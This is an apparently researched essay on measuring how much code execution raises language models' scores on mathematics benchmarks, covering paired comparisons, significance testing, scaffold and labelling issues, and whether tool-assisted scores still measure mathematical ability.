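The record should also list who had access to the problems before the test. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and their solutions when GPT-5.4 Pro was tested. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. These results show no sign that access helped, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

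### Three scores for o3-mini

OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, 2025. A chart in the announcement showed a score of about 9% on FrontierMath without tools or a calculator. According to the text below the chart, o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored over 32% on the first attempt "when prompted to use a Python tool". OpenAI called its numbers provisional. Treated as a paired comparison, the two scores give a tool gain of about 23 percentage points.

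Epoch AI then tested o3-mini at high effort on its own scaffold, also with Python. It scored 11%, as *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post by a former competitor at the International Mathematical Olympiad, noted soon afterwards. Filling in the fields shows how little the three scores have in common:

| Field | OpenAI, no tools | OpenAI, Python | Epoch AI, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
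| Score | About 9% | Over 32% | 11% |
| Interpreter | None | Python, in the prompt | Python, optional |
| Libraries | None | Not stated | Standard library and eight others |
| Time limit per call | None needed | Not stated | 30 seconds |
| Calls and tokens | Not stated | Not stated | No cap on calls; about 100,000 tokens (inferred) |
| Web search | None | Not stated | None |
| Attempts and voting | One attempt | One attempt; internal voting not stated | One attempt |
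| Who ran the test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Problem set | Probably 180 problems | Probably 180 problems | 290 problems |

The entries for Epoch AI come from its published scaffold, and the token figure is a tenth of the present budget.

Something besides Python in OpenAI's higher-scoring run probably accounts for much of o3-mini's rise from 9% to 32%. If Python alone had caused the rise, Epoch AI should have seen a large gain too, but its score was only two points above OpenAI's text-only result. Chance could easily produce a difference that small on tests of this size.

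The most likely explanation is the amount of reasoning. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had seen the model's reasoning from that run and commented under the blog post that it was extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had produced the higher scores, but named heavy computing, tools, the scaffold and majority voting as possible causes. Another commenter thought OpenAI had tested a non-public internal version.

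For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) later had 14 mathematicians study 29 of these solutions. One reviewer said the model was "not afraid to compute and write code when needed", so Python may well have helped. But OpenAI had run the test on its own scaffold, and Epoch AI never saw the code or the tools.

The different problem sets can't easily explain the gap. A score above 32% on 180 problems means at least 58 correct answers. Suppose that Epoch AI's later set kept all the old problems except the ten it made public, that o3-mini had solved all ten of those, and that it would have failed every new problem. With the same results on the remaining old problems, it would still get 48 out of 290 right, or about 17%, well above 11%.

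Python's contribution may still have been large. Code may help much more when a model has enough tokens to run many experiments, in which case the long reasoning would have made the interpreter more useful. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to give o3-mini the same long reasoning time on the same problems without Python. The 23 points measure the combined effect of everything that differed between OpenAI's two runs.

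### How labels get lost or mislead

OpenAI stated that one of its o3-mini scores used Python, but rankings often place scores with different tool conditions side by side. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported AIME 2025 scores of 98.4% and 99.5% with Python, and wrote that these "should not be compared" with the scores of models without tools. Yet OpenAI's chart for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, appears to make that comparison. Under the heading "With Tools", it shows o3-mini at 86.5% on AIME 2025, next to four models at 97.9% or higher. The chart doesn't explain the asterisk after o3-mini's name, but it probably means that o3-mini had no tools, since the neighbouring chart of scores "Without Tools" has no asterisk.

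Independent leaderboards have the same problem. AI Stats' *GPT 5* gives GPT-5 a score of 1.00 on AIME 2025 and ranks it third among all models. An information column says "With Python", but this doesn't affect the ranking. An analyst who copies only the score and rank will have no record that Python was allowed.

On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the label "with tools" often covers both code execution and web search. ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, scored 41.6% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. The agent chose its own tools, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists as web research, a visual browser and a terminal that runs code. In a second test, the agent made up to eight attempts at each question, and OpenAI took the answer in which the agent expressed the most confidence. The extra attempts alone raised the score by 2.8 points,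 to 44.4%.

A web search can help in ways that a calculation can't, and sometimes it finds the exact answer. In its April tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked some websites, had another model check each attempt for leaked answers, and marked suspicious attempts as wrong. Most of these attempts involved questions whose exact solutions were on several websites unrelated to the benchmark. OpenAI also warned that others might not be able to reproduce its results, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service use different search systems.

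This ambiguity persists in 2026. According to *HLE With Tools*, a ranking on the score-compiling site LLM Reference, DeepSeek's published results for V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam are 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, but the results don't list the tools. The 17.3-point gain could come from code, search or both. Another entry in the ranking lists web search, web page retrieval and code execution, and a limit of a million tokens. Separate leaderboards for models with tools, such as Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, keep these scores apart from text-only ones, but they don't separate code from search unless they also record which tools each model had.

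Developers also change whether they emphasise scores with or without tools from one release to the next. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement highlighted AIME scores with Python. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025), and *Introducing GPT‑5* gave its main AIME score as 94.6% without tools. Someone who copied only the headline numbers would see a fall from 99.5% to 94.6% in less than four months. Both announcements stated the tool condition, so the decline appears only if the reader drops those labels. For FrontierMath, OpenAI stated the condition for o3-mini in January 2025 but omitted it for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

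### How much scaffolds matter in general

Scaffolds can change scores a great deal even when every version of the test offers Python. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with one scaffold and 84% with another, a gap of 28 points. These scores leave out runs affected by a software fault; counting those runs as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap combines the effect of those tools with the way the scaffold organised the work. Starace also cites a 2025 result from Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% when testers made little effort to draw out its abilities and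 62.2% when they made more. Neither comparison isolates code execution, so neither can be used to estimate how much it raises scores on a mathematics test.

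## Measuring the gain on the same model

A paired comparison measures how much code execution adds to a score by running the same model on the same problems with and without it. Both runs need the same limits on tokens and attempts, because the gap between the scores would include the effect of any other difference.

The model is the most important thing to keep fixed. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which could not run code, solved 24 of 32 numerical problems. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, OpenAI's Python tool, had solved only 10 of them. Subtracting one score from the other would give a gain from code execution of −44 points. Presumably the newer model reasoned so much better that it scored higher even without Python. Comparing an old text-only model with a new one that has Python would overstate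 the gain, because the difference would also include all the other progress between the two models.

### Counting the problems that change

Using the same problems also makes the result more precise. Problems that the model gets right in both conditions, or wrong in both, have no effect on the gain. Only the ones that change matter. If *b* problems go from wrong to right when the model gets Python, and *c* go from right to wrong, then on a test of *n* problems

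tool gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*.

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, if the *n* problems are a random sample of similar problems. The true gain usually lies within two standard errors of the measured gain.

Suppose a model solves 15 of 30 AIME problems text-only and 20 with Python. The gain is 16.7 points, but its reliability depends on how many problems changed in each direction:

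| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain | Standard error | Chance of a split this uneven if Python has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16.7 points | 6.8 points | 6% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7 points | 8.3 points | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 16.7 points | 12.5 points | 30% |

The last column uses the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. If Python made no difference, a problem whose result changed would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so five changes would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With so few changes, this test is safer than the rule of two standard errors, under which the top row would count as a real gain.

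None of the three results is significant at the usual 5% level. To reach that level on a single run of 30 problems, the model must solve at least six problems with Python that it misses in text, and miss none that it solves in text, a gain of 20 points. If it misses one, it must solve eight. The bottom row assumes that a model's success on a problem in text is independent of its success with code. The standard error is then the same as for two separate sets of 30 problems, so pairing does not reduce it.

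A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often run each problem several times. The gain on each problem is then the share of correct attempts with Python minus the share without it, and the overall gain is the average of these 30 differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √30. Sixteen attempts per problem give 480 answers in each condition, but treating them as 480 separate problems would make the result look more certain than it is.

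### Codex and its controls

Some of the best-controlled early comparisons come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 tested program-aided reasoning mainly on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Before each problem, they showed the model a few solved examples, with the solutions written in words in one condition and as programs in the other. They averaged three runs, with the examples in a different order each time.

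On GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6% when it solved the problems in text and 72.0% when it wrote programs. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the gain of 6.4 points is about 84 problems. The two scores don't show how many problems changed in each direction, but they do limit the standard error of the gain. Even if Codex had solved in text every problem that it failed with programs, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Luck in the choice of problems is therefore very unlikely to explain the gain. On six other collections of school word problems, the gains ranged from 2.7 to 7.0 points.

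On GSM-HARD, the version with large numbers, the score rose 38.1 points, from 23.1% with text only to 61.2% with programs. Elsewhere the paper gives the text-only score as 20.1% and 23.3%, which makes little difference. The answer key is a bigger concern, because the researchers produced most of it with their own method. When a program had solved the original GSM8K problem, they put the larger number into it and used the output as the new answer. If the program had reached the original answer by faulty reasoning, the new answer would be wrong, and other programs might match it. The researchers checked 25 programs and found no such case.

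Some of the altered problems also make no sense. One originally described a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, 12 of them red. The GSM-HARD version has 9,318,738 red cars but still 75 cars in total, so the number of yellow cars is negative. A program returns the negative number, while a model that reasons in words might change its answer because a negative number of cars is impossible.

Several further experiments on GSM8K help to explain why the programs worked:

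| What Codex did | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Gave the answer with no steps | 19.7% |
| Wrote a program and worked out the result itself | 23.2% |
| Wrote a one-line program, which Python ran | 47.8% |
| Wrote a program with single letters as variable names, which Python ran | 59.0% |
| Reasoned in a chain of thought | 65.6% |
| Wrote a full program, which Python ran | 72.0% |

When Codex wrote the program but had to work out the output itself instead of running the code, it scored 23.2%, far worse than with an ordinary chain of thought. The main reason code execution raises scores therefore can't be that writing code makes a model set out its steps more clearly.

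Another possibility was that Python only corrects arithmetic slips in otherwise sound solutions. Other researchers had already added a calculator to Codex's chains of thought, which raised the GSM8K score by 2.3 points, about a third of the gain from programs. That suggests that programs do more than fix arithmetic, but the calculator could miss many of the calculations in a written solution, which weakens the comparison. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which lists the same 2.3 points, attributes this limitation to the calculator's rigid rules.

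Accurate calculation isn't enough. In the one-line programs, Python did all the arithmetic, but the model had to fit its whole solution into a single expression, and its score fell by 24 points. Meaningful variable names also mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced names such as `bagel_cost` with single letters, Codex did worse than with a chain of thought. Adding comments to explain the letters raised the score to 69.0%.

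Majority voting tests whether a text-only model can close the gap by answering each problem many times. When Codex answered each GSM8K problem 40 times and only the most common answer counted, it scored 78.0% in text and 80.4% with programs. The gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4, probably because random mistakes lead to different wrong answers, so a wrong answer is seldom the most common one. This suggests that Codex didn't need Python to find the right answer to most of these problems. However, the 78.0% comes from an earlier study, which may have used different settings.

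Gao and colleagues also tested whether using only small numbers in the solved examples had lowered the text-only score on GSM-HARD. When they put large numbers in the examples, the score rose only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

Their last control compared three of OpenAI's text-davinci models, which had mainly learned from ordinary text. On GSM8K, the weakest, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with a chain of thought and only 8.6% with programs. Programs raised text-davinci-002 from 46.9% to 65.8% and text-davinci-003 from 65.3% to 69.8%. A model has to write code well enough before Python can help it. Python added less for text-davinci-003 because that model had become much better at reasoning in words.

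### The same models with other prompts and problems

Chen and colleagues published their version of the method shortly after Gao and colleagues. They tested Codex on five sets of word problems and three sets of questions about company finances, with four to eight solved examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, Codex scored 63.1% with a chain of thought and 71.6% with programs, a gain of 8.5 points. This gain is larger than the one Gao and colleagues found because the text-only score is 2.5 points below the one they report for the same model and test. Gao and colleagues reused examples from previous work, while Chen and colleagues chose examples for each test by trying them on a small validation set.

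The largest gains came on two of the financial tests, where the numbers often run into the millions. On FinQA, Codex scored 40.4% with text alone and 64.5% with Python, even though Chen and colleagues graded the text-only answers more leniently, accepting errors of up to 0.1%. Voting over 40 samples raised the scores to 44.4% and 68.1%, leaving a gap of 23.7 points. Voting can correct an occasional slip, but it doesn't help when the model gets a calculation wrong nearly every time.

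Long calculations have the same problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sum with 50 additions. If a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets them all right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, programs accordingly helped most with equations, repeated steps, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics. They made little difference in geometry and probability, and in plain arithmetic, perhaps because those questions needed only a few easy operations.

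Python doesn't fix other errors. The researchers examined 198 answers that the model had produced with programs and that were marked wrong on TAT-QA, another financial test. In 47% the model had put the wrong values into its variables, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. They thought the remaining 5% were correct.

Stronger models had less room to improve on GSM8K, but they still gained. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 rose from 92.0% to 97.2% when it used programs. Gou and colleagues, who mainly studied the trained model ToRA, also tested GPT-4 with programs and got 94.2%. Both list 92.0% as the text-only score, so the tool gain is 5.2 or 2.2 points, depending on how the testers prompted for programs. Both teams probably copied the 92.0% from elsewhere, in which case neither gain is a strict paired comparison.

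Gou and colleagues ran GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten tests. The table gives the tool gains in percentage points, with four small tests averaged as MAWPS:

| Test | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.2 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| SVAMP | +1.7 | −5.2 | +1.0 |
| ASDiv | +1.3 | −6.3 | −4.1 |
| MAWPS | +0.1 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| MATH | +9.3 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
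| TabMWP | +28.8 | +10.8 | +2.0 |
| GSM-HARD | +12.9 | +11.7 | +14.0 |

The top four rows are school word problems with mostly easy arithmetic. A program removes few errors on these problems and gives the model a new way to make one, and ChatGPT lost points on all four. All three models gained on competition problems (MATH), questions about tables (TabMWP) and problems with large numbers (GSM-HARD). ChatGPT gained one point on average, but its changes ranged from −6.3 to +11.7, so correcting every score by one point would give the wrong result for nearly every test.

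### A model told not to use code

By 2023 a model could run code several times while it worked on a problem, and testers had to switch this off to get a text-only score. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter on MATH. It scored 69.7%, which they compared with 42.2% for plain GPT-4, a difference of 27.5 points. Their table also lists GPT-4 with a chain of thought at 50.4%, which would reduce the difference to 19.3 points. Because GPT-4 Code Interpreter was also a later version of the model, neither difference measures the effect of code alone.

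A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers gave GPT-4 Code Interpreter three prompts, which barred code, allowed a single block of code, or set no restriction. Allowing a single block added 6.9 points over no code. Unrestricted use raised the score further, and the model then typically ran code several times per problem. Zhou and colleagues think the extra gain likely came from writing code in short pieces between steps of reasoning and from the model's ability to correct itself when a result looked wrong.

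They then asked the model to check its answers with code, and its score rose from 69.7% to 73.5%. As a control, they had it check in words instead, and the score fell from 69.7% to 69.3%, so a reminder to check the work didn't help by itself. The benefit of checking with code depended on the subject. Number theory rose by 8.4 points, from 77.2% to 85.6%, while geometry rose by only 0.6, from 53.4% to 54.0%.

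The study's headline result is a rise from 53.9% to 84.3%. The lower figure is the previous best score, which GPT-4 had reached with a different prompting method. The higher figure came from combining the newer model, Python, the checks in code and a vote over 16 attempts that gave more weight to answers that passed those checks. Charting the two figures as "without code" and "with code" would show a tool gain of 30 points, more than four times what a single block of code added.

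Even the comparison between prompts has a weakness, because a model that normally solves problems with Python may do unusually badly when a prompt forbids it. This problem gets worse as developers train models to rely more on code.

### Models trained to use code

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives scores with and without Python for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. With Python, its average score over 16 attempts at each problem rose from 8.1% to 25.8% on AIME 2024 (from about 2.4 problems solved to 7.7) and from 5.0% to 18.8% on AIME 2025. On OlymMATH, a set of 100 olympiad problems, its score rose from 3.4% to 18.4%.

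The gain on the easier MATH-500 was only 3.8 points, from 75.0% to 78.8%, or 19 problems. These scores come from one attempt per problem, and the totals aren't enough to tell whether the gain is reliable. If the model solved 29 problems only with Python and 10 only without it, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the gain would be clear. If those counts were 69 and 50, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the gain could easily be due to chance.

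Bai and colleagues also trained the base version of this model with reinforcement learning on 38,000 problems, letting it call Python up to four times per problem. By the end of training, it wrote code for nearly every problem. They then measured how many problems the model solved at least once in many attempts, before and after training, with and without code execution. Before training, it already solved far more problems with code than with text alone. After training, its performance dropped significantly without code execution. They thought it had come to depend on running code and struggled to adapt.

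That drop is a poor measure of the tool gain because it includes both the help that Python gives and any ability or habit of reasoning in text that the model lost in training. A better baseline for a code-trained model is a second copy of the same starting model, trained in text on the same problems, with the same number of steps and token limits. The tool gain is then the difference between the two models' scores, with each model tested in the way it was trained to work.

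Such controls are uncommon, and the resulting error can be large. Bai and colleagues compare their model mainly with models that other teams trained on other data. Lin and Xu trained a suitable text-only copy, but their published comparison may not use it. The 70-billion-parameter version of ToRA scored 49.7% on MATH, while the same base model trained on written solutions scored 14.9%. But ToRA learned from about 69,000 solutions from GPT-4 and other models, and the text-only model learned from the 15,000 that came with GSM8K and MATH. The 34.8-point difference therefore mixes the effect of Python with that of more and different training data. Without extra training, using programs had raised this base model's score by only 3.9 points.

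A text-only model matched most of the gain that Li and colleagues got by training a small model to use Python. They started from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 48.1% on five mathematics tests in text. After training with Python, including reinforcement learning, their best small model averaged 58.3%, about 10 points higher. DeepScaleR, which another team had trained from the same starting model by text-only reinforcement learning, averaged 56.3%. Most of the remaining two-point difference came from one set of olympiad problems, where the model with Python led by 7.1 points. It also led by 3.1 points on AIME 2024, but the two were 0.2 points apart on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and DeepScaleR led slightly on MATH-500. The teams used different data and methods, so the two-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, but it suggests that training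 explains much of the 10-point gain.

The measured gain from tools can also change with the token limit, even if the model and the problems stay the same. On the two AIMEs and OlymMATH, the code-trained model from Bai and colleagues averaged 34.4% with about 1,700 tokens per answer. A text-only model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 44.7% with about 13,800. A tester who allowed each model 2,000 tokens would probably find a large advantage for code, while one who allowed 16,000 might conclude that the text-only model was better.

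An interpreter can also cause wrong answers. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses from their trained model to AIME problems. Among the 615 wrong responses, 36% contained only code that ran without errors. The researchers suspect that the model tends to accept a result once its code has run, even if the program solves the wrong problem. Among the 345 correct responses, 39.4% included at least one program that failed, and the error message may have prompted the model to rethink. The share of programs that run successfully therefore can't replace a count of the problems the model solves only with Python and those it solves only without it.

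### Pairs near the top of the scale

Developers' reported scores for recent models leave little room for a gain on AIME. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025 without tools, so even a perfect score with Python would add only 5.4 points, or 1.6 problems out of 30. A single run could not show a statistically significant improvement, because that requires a gain of at least six problems.

Scores reported only with tools are even less useful for measuring the gain. In OpenAI's comparison of models with tools on AIME 2025, the open model gpt-oss-20b scores 98.7% and the larger gpt-oss-120b scores 97.9%, a difference of about a quarter of a problem per attempt. In logits the difference is 0.49, more than the 0.30 that Codex gained on all of GSM8K with programs.

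Copying errors also matter at scores this high. Li and colleagues list o3 at 98.7% on AIME 2025 and o4-mini at 98.4% on AIME 2024. OpenAI's chart gives 98.4% for o3 and 98.7% for o4-mini, so the two numbers seem to be swapped. The error is only 0.3 percentage points, but it shifts each score by 0.21 logits. At 100% the logit is infinite, so no logit gain can be calculated.

Harder tests leave more room for scores to rise, but the published comparisons often change something besides access to Python. DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained 17.3 points (0.70 logits) on Humanity's Last Exam, but some of that gain may come from web search. Part of o3-mini's gain on FrontierMath probably comes from longer reasoning.

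### The gains in points and logits

The table below lists pairs of scores where code execution is the main difference. The logit gain is the logit of the score with code minus the logit of the text-only score. An asterisk means the two scores came, or probably came, from different studies.

| Model and test | Text-only | With code | Points | Logits | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | +6.4 | +0.30 | Gao and colleagues |
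| Codex, GSM8K, 40 votes* | 78.0% | 80.4% | +2.4 | +0.15 | Gao and colleagues |
| Codex, GSM-HARD | 23.1% | 61.2% | +38.1 | +1.66 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-001, GSM8K | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 | −1.34 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 | +0.78 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 | +0.21 | Gao and colleagues |
| Codex, FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% | +24.1 | +0.99 | Chen and colleagues |
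| Codex, FinQA, 40 votes | 44.4% | 68.1% | +23.7 | +0.98 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4, GSM8K* | 92.0% | 97.2% | +5.2 | +1.10 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4, GSM8K* | 92.0% | 94.2% | +2.2 | +0.35 | Gou and colleagues |
| GPT-4, MATH* | 42.5% | 51.8% | +9.3 | +0.37 | Gou and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 83.0% | 77.8% | −5.2 | −0.33 | Gou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 78.8% | +3.8 | +0.21 | Bai and colleagues |
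| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 8.1% | 25.8% | +17.7 | +1.37 | Bai and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 18.8% | +13.8 | +1.48 | Bai and colleagues |

The table omits GPT-4 Code Interpreter's 6.9-point gain on MATH from one block of code, because Zhou and colleagues report only the difference. In the middle of the scale, 6.9 points is about 0.3 logits.

The gain from running code varies too much with the model, the benchmark and the use of voting to be summarized by a single number. On GSM8K, it ranges from −17.9 to +18.9 points across models. For Codex, it is six times as large on GSM-HARD as on GSM8K, and voting removes most of the gain on GSM8K but hardly any on FinQA.

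How close a score already is to 100% also matters, and the choice of scale can reverse the ranking. In the results from Chen and colleagues, Codex gained slightly more than GPT-4 on GSM8K in percentage points, but GPT-4 gained more than three times as much in logits. Programs cut GPT-4's errors by about two-thirds, from 8.0% of problems to 2.8%, and Codex's by less than a fifth, from 34.4% to 28.0%. Logits reflect this difference, but a model's gain in logits can still vary between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained 0.21 logits on MATH-500 and 1.48 on AIME 2025.

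An analyst who has no paired comparison for a model should therefore use the gain measured on a model of similar strength, on the same test, with a similar text-only score and the same number of attempts. If several pairs fit, their spread gives a rough idea of how far off the estimate could be. Two teams measured gains of 0.35 and 1.10 logits for GPT-4 on GSM8K, and only their prompts differed.

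## Deciding whether the test still measures the same ability

Whether a higher score with tools is still evidence of mathematical ability depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Measuring the gain from tools doesn't settle this.

### What a score is evidence for

Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. It distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure (the construct) from the task the model performs, the metric that scores it, and the claim people make from the score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles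 that introduced benchmarks, and only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. Arithmetic is a possible confounder, an ability the task requires but the test isn't meant to measure. Cobbe and colleagues dealt with it by giving their models a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather build the calculator into the test, so that each model answers with an expression, the grading program evaluates it, and every model gets the same help. On GSM8K, running a little code arguably makes the score better evidence of reasoning.

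On a test where calculation is part of the ability being measured, the same help makes the score worse evidence of that ability. AIME is closer to that kind of test, although its text-only scores have limits too. Bean and colleagues point out that writers of calculator-free exams choose numbers that are easy to work with, so good results on AIME wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

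If a model scores 95% on AIME with Python, the score is direct evidence that the model gets the right answer to such problems when it has an interpreter. It is weaker evidence that the model can reason unaided, because on some problems a short search replaces most of the reasoning. It is weaker still as evidence that the model would be useful to mathematicians, because they seldom need short numerical answers that are already known.

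### The case against Python on AIME and HMMT

xAI reported higher AIME and HMMT scores for Grok 4 when the model could use Python. In a 2025 report that xAI paid for but did not control, Epoch AI advised readers to disregard those scores. The contests' authors write the problems for students working by hand, and don't intend them to stay hard for someone who can write code. The report's example was Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I, which is easy with a program but which Grok 4 got right in only 2 of 100 attempts without one.

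According to Epoch AI, students in these contests need a firm grasp of advanced school mathematics and the ability to do fairly long calculations quickly and correctly. Creativity matters only because a clever shortcut saves time. If that is right, accurate calculation is a large part of what AIME measures, and Python takes over much of it. The score then loses what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which requires the tasks to represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon.

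Problem 9 from the same exam illustrates the difference. The parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 turns 60° anticlockwise around the origin, and the contestant has to find the point in the fourth quadrant where the old and new curves meet. A clever student notices that, for this symmetrical curve, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line *y* = −√3*x*. The point lies on that line, so

*x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0,

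which is a quadratic equation that any contestant can solve. Language models, Epoch AI found, work out the equation of the rotated curve and combine it with the original to get

3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

In text, the model then has to solve this equation step by step. With Python, it can hand the equation to an algebra library.

But the example also complicates the objection, because if models grind through the algebra even in text, a text-only score doesn't measure the ability to spot shortcuts that sets the best students apart. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Position*. Test developers calibrate an exam on a particular group of people, and a score may mean something else for a different group. Before comparing models with people, researchers would have to show that the exam measures the same thing in both, which is called measurement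 invariance. A ban on Python doesn't show this, because a model that follows the same rules as the students may still succeed for different reasons.

Epoch AI's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. A model tested on text alone has to complete long calculations correctly, and a model with Python often doesn't have to, so a score with Python can't substitute for a text-only score.

### The case for allowing it

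Some benchmarks are designed for solvers who have a computer. In the blog post *FrontierMath*, Evan Chen (vEnhance, 2024) contrasts that benchmark with contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where he has graded solutions. A good olympiad problem needs a new idea, takes little work once the solver has the idea, and requires no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the demand for insight but reverses the other two requirements, because it was designed for a solver with a Python console and plenty of reference texts. The solver implements an algorithm instead of writing a proof, so the benchmark can include serious questions whose answers a program can check. Chen concedes that an algorithm isn't a perfect substitute for a proof, but he says the organisers were ruthless about rejecting problems whose answers they thought a solver could guess from a pattern.

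Access to code doesn't have to remove the mathematics from a test. Project Euler is a collection of mathematical problems for people who write programs, so its solvers all have computers. *Some Reflections on Solving Every Project Euler Problem* reports that the hardest ones can occupy medallists from the mathematics and informatics olympiads for days or even weeks. At the beginning of 2023, its author had solved about 425 of some 820 problems and estimated that this was roughly 20% of the real work.

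For problems like these, the text-only score is the one that may not measure the intended ability. A model might find the right idea and still fail because it can't do, in text alone, a computation that the problem's author meant for a computer. Epoch AI gives models Python on FrontierMath but objects to its use on AIME. These positions are consistent because both follow the intentions of the problem writers.

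Mathematicians also use computers in their work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, asks models to test ideas, run simulations and do long routine calculations, according to an OpenAI article about his work. He finds them useful as assistants but doesn't consider them peers. Epoch AI hired two other mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to try Grok 4. Naskręcki liked the way it explored ideas with small Python scripts, and Panova noticed that it worked through small examples more readily than other models. A test that bans the interpreter has less ecological validity, or relevance to real settings, if it is used to support a claim about helping mathematicians like these.

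Neither mathematician thought computation was enough. Panova found that Grok 4 didn't seem to understand how much detail a proof needs. Naskręcki warned that its convincing but incorrect proofs could seriously sidetrack a working mathematician. A benchmark that checks only a final answer, with or without Python, would miss both problems.

In July 2025, Tao argued on social media that it is a mistake to treat AI capability as a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how people report the results. He compared this with the IMO, where students have only pen and paper, four and a half hours for three problems, and no contact with their teammates. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likens a model that writes many solutions and submits the best one to several students who work separately and then hand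 in a single paper. On this view, a score with Python is as legitimate as one without, provided people report the tool condition with it.

OpenAI took a middle position when it released o3 and o4-mini. It accepted that a computer makes AIME considerably easier, but presented o4-mini's score with Python as an example of how effectively the model uses its tools. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason about when and how to use tools. Testing that skill requires Python access, but AIME is a weak test of it because a problem that a few lines of code can solve requires little judgement about what to compute.

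### Better answers and weaker written solutions

The arguments on both sides make assumptions about how models use an interpreter. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied this in *From Proof to Program* by comparing whole solutions. They suspected that a model with Python narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute, a failure they call tool-induced myopia. A model can use code for exact calculation and still avoid this failure if it also gives the necessary derivation.

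The researchers who built the PYMATH benchmark started with 3,472 competition problems and asked GPT-5 whether Python would help with each one and whether Python alone would be enough. They selected the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged that Python would help but not be enough. About 86% of these came from Omni-MATH, and only 13 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 qualified. The researchers used 1,000 of the selected problems for testing and kept the rest for training.

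The study tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with and without Python. Each model used its developer's own interpreter and chose when to run code. The study measured the share of correct final answers and, only where the final answer was correct, assessed the written solution in three ways. For the miss rate, GPT-5 split a reference solution into steps and counted the share missing from the model's solution. For the win rate, GPT-5 read the model's two solutions to the same problem in random order and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. For the step score, a smaller model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps judged each step separately.

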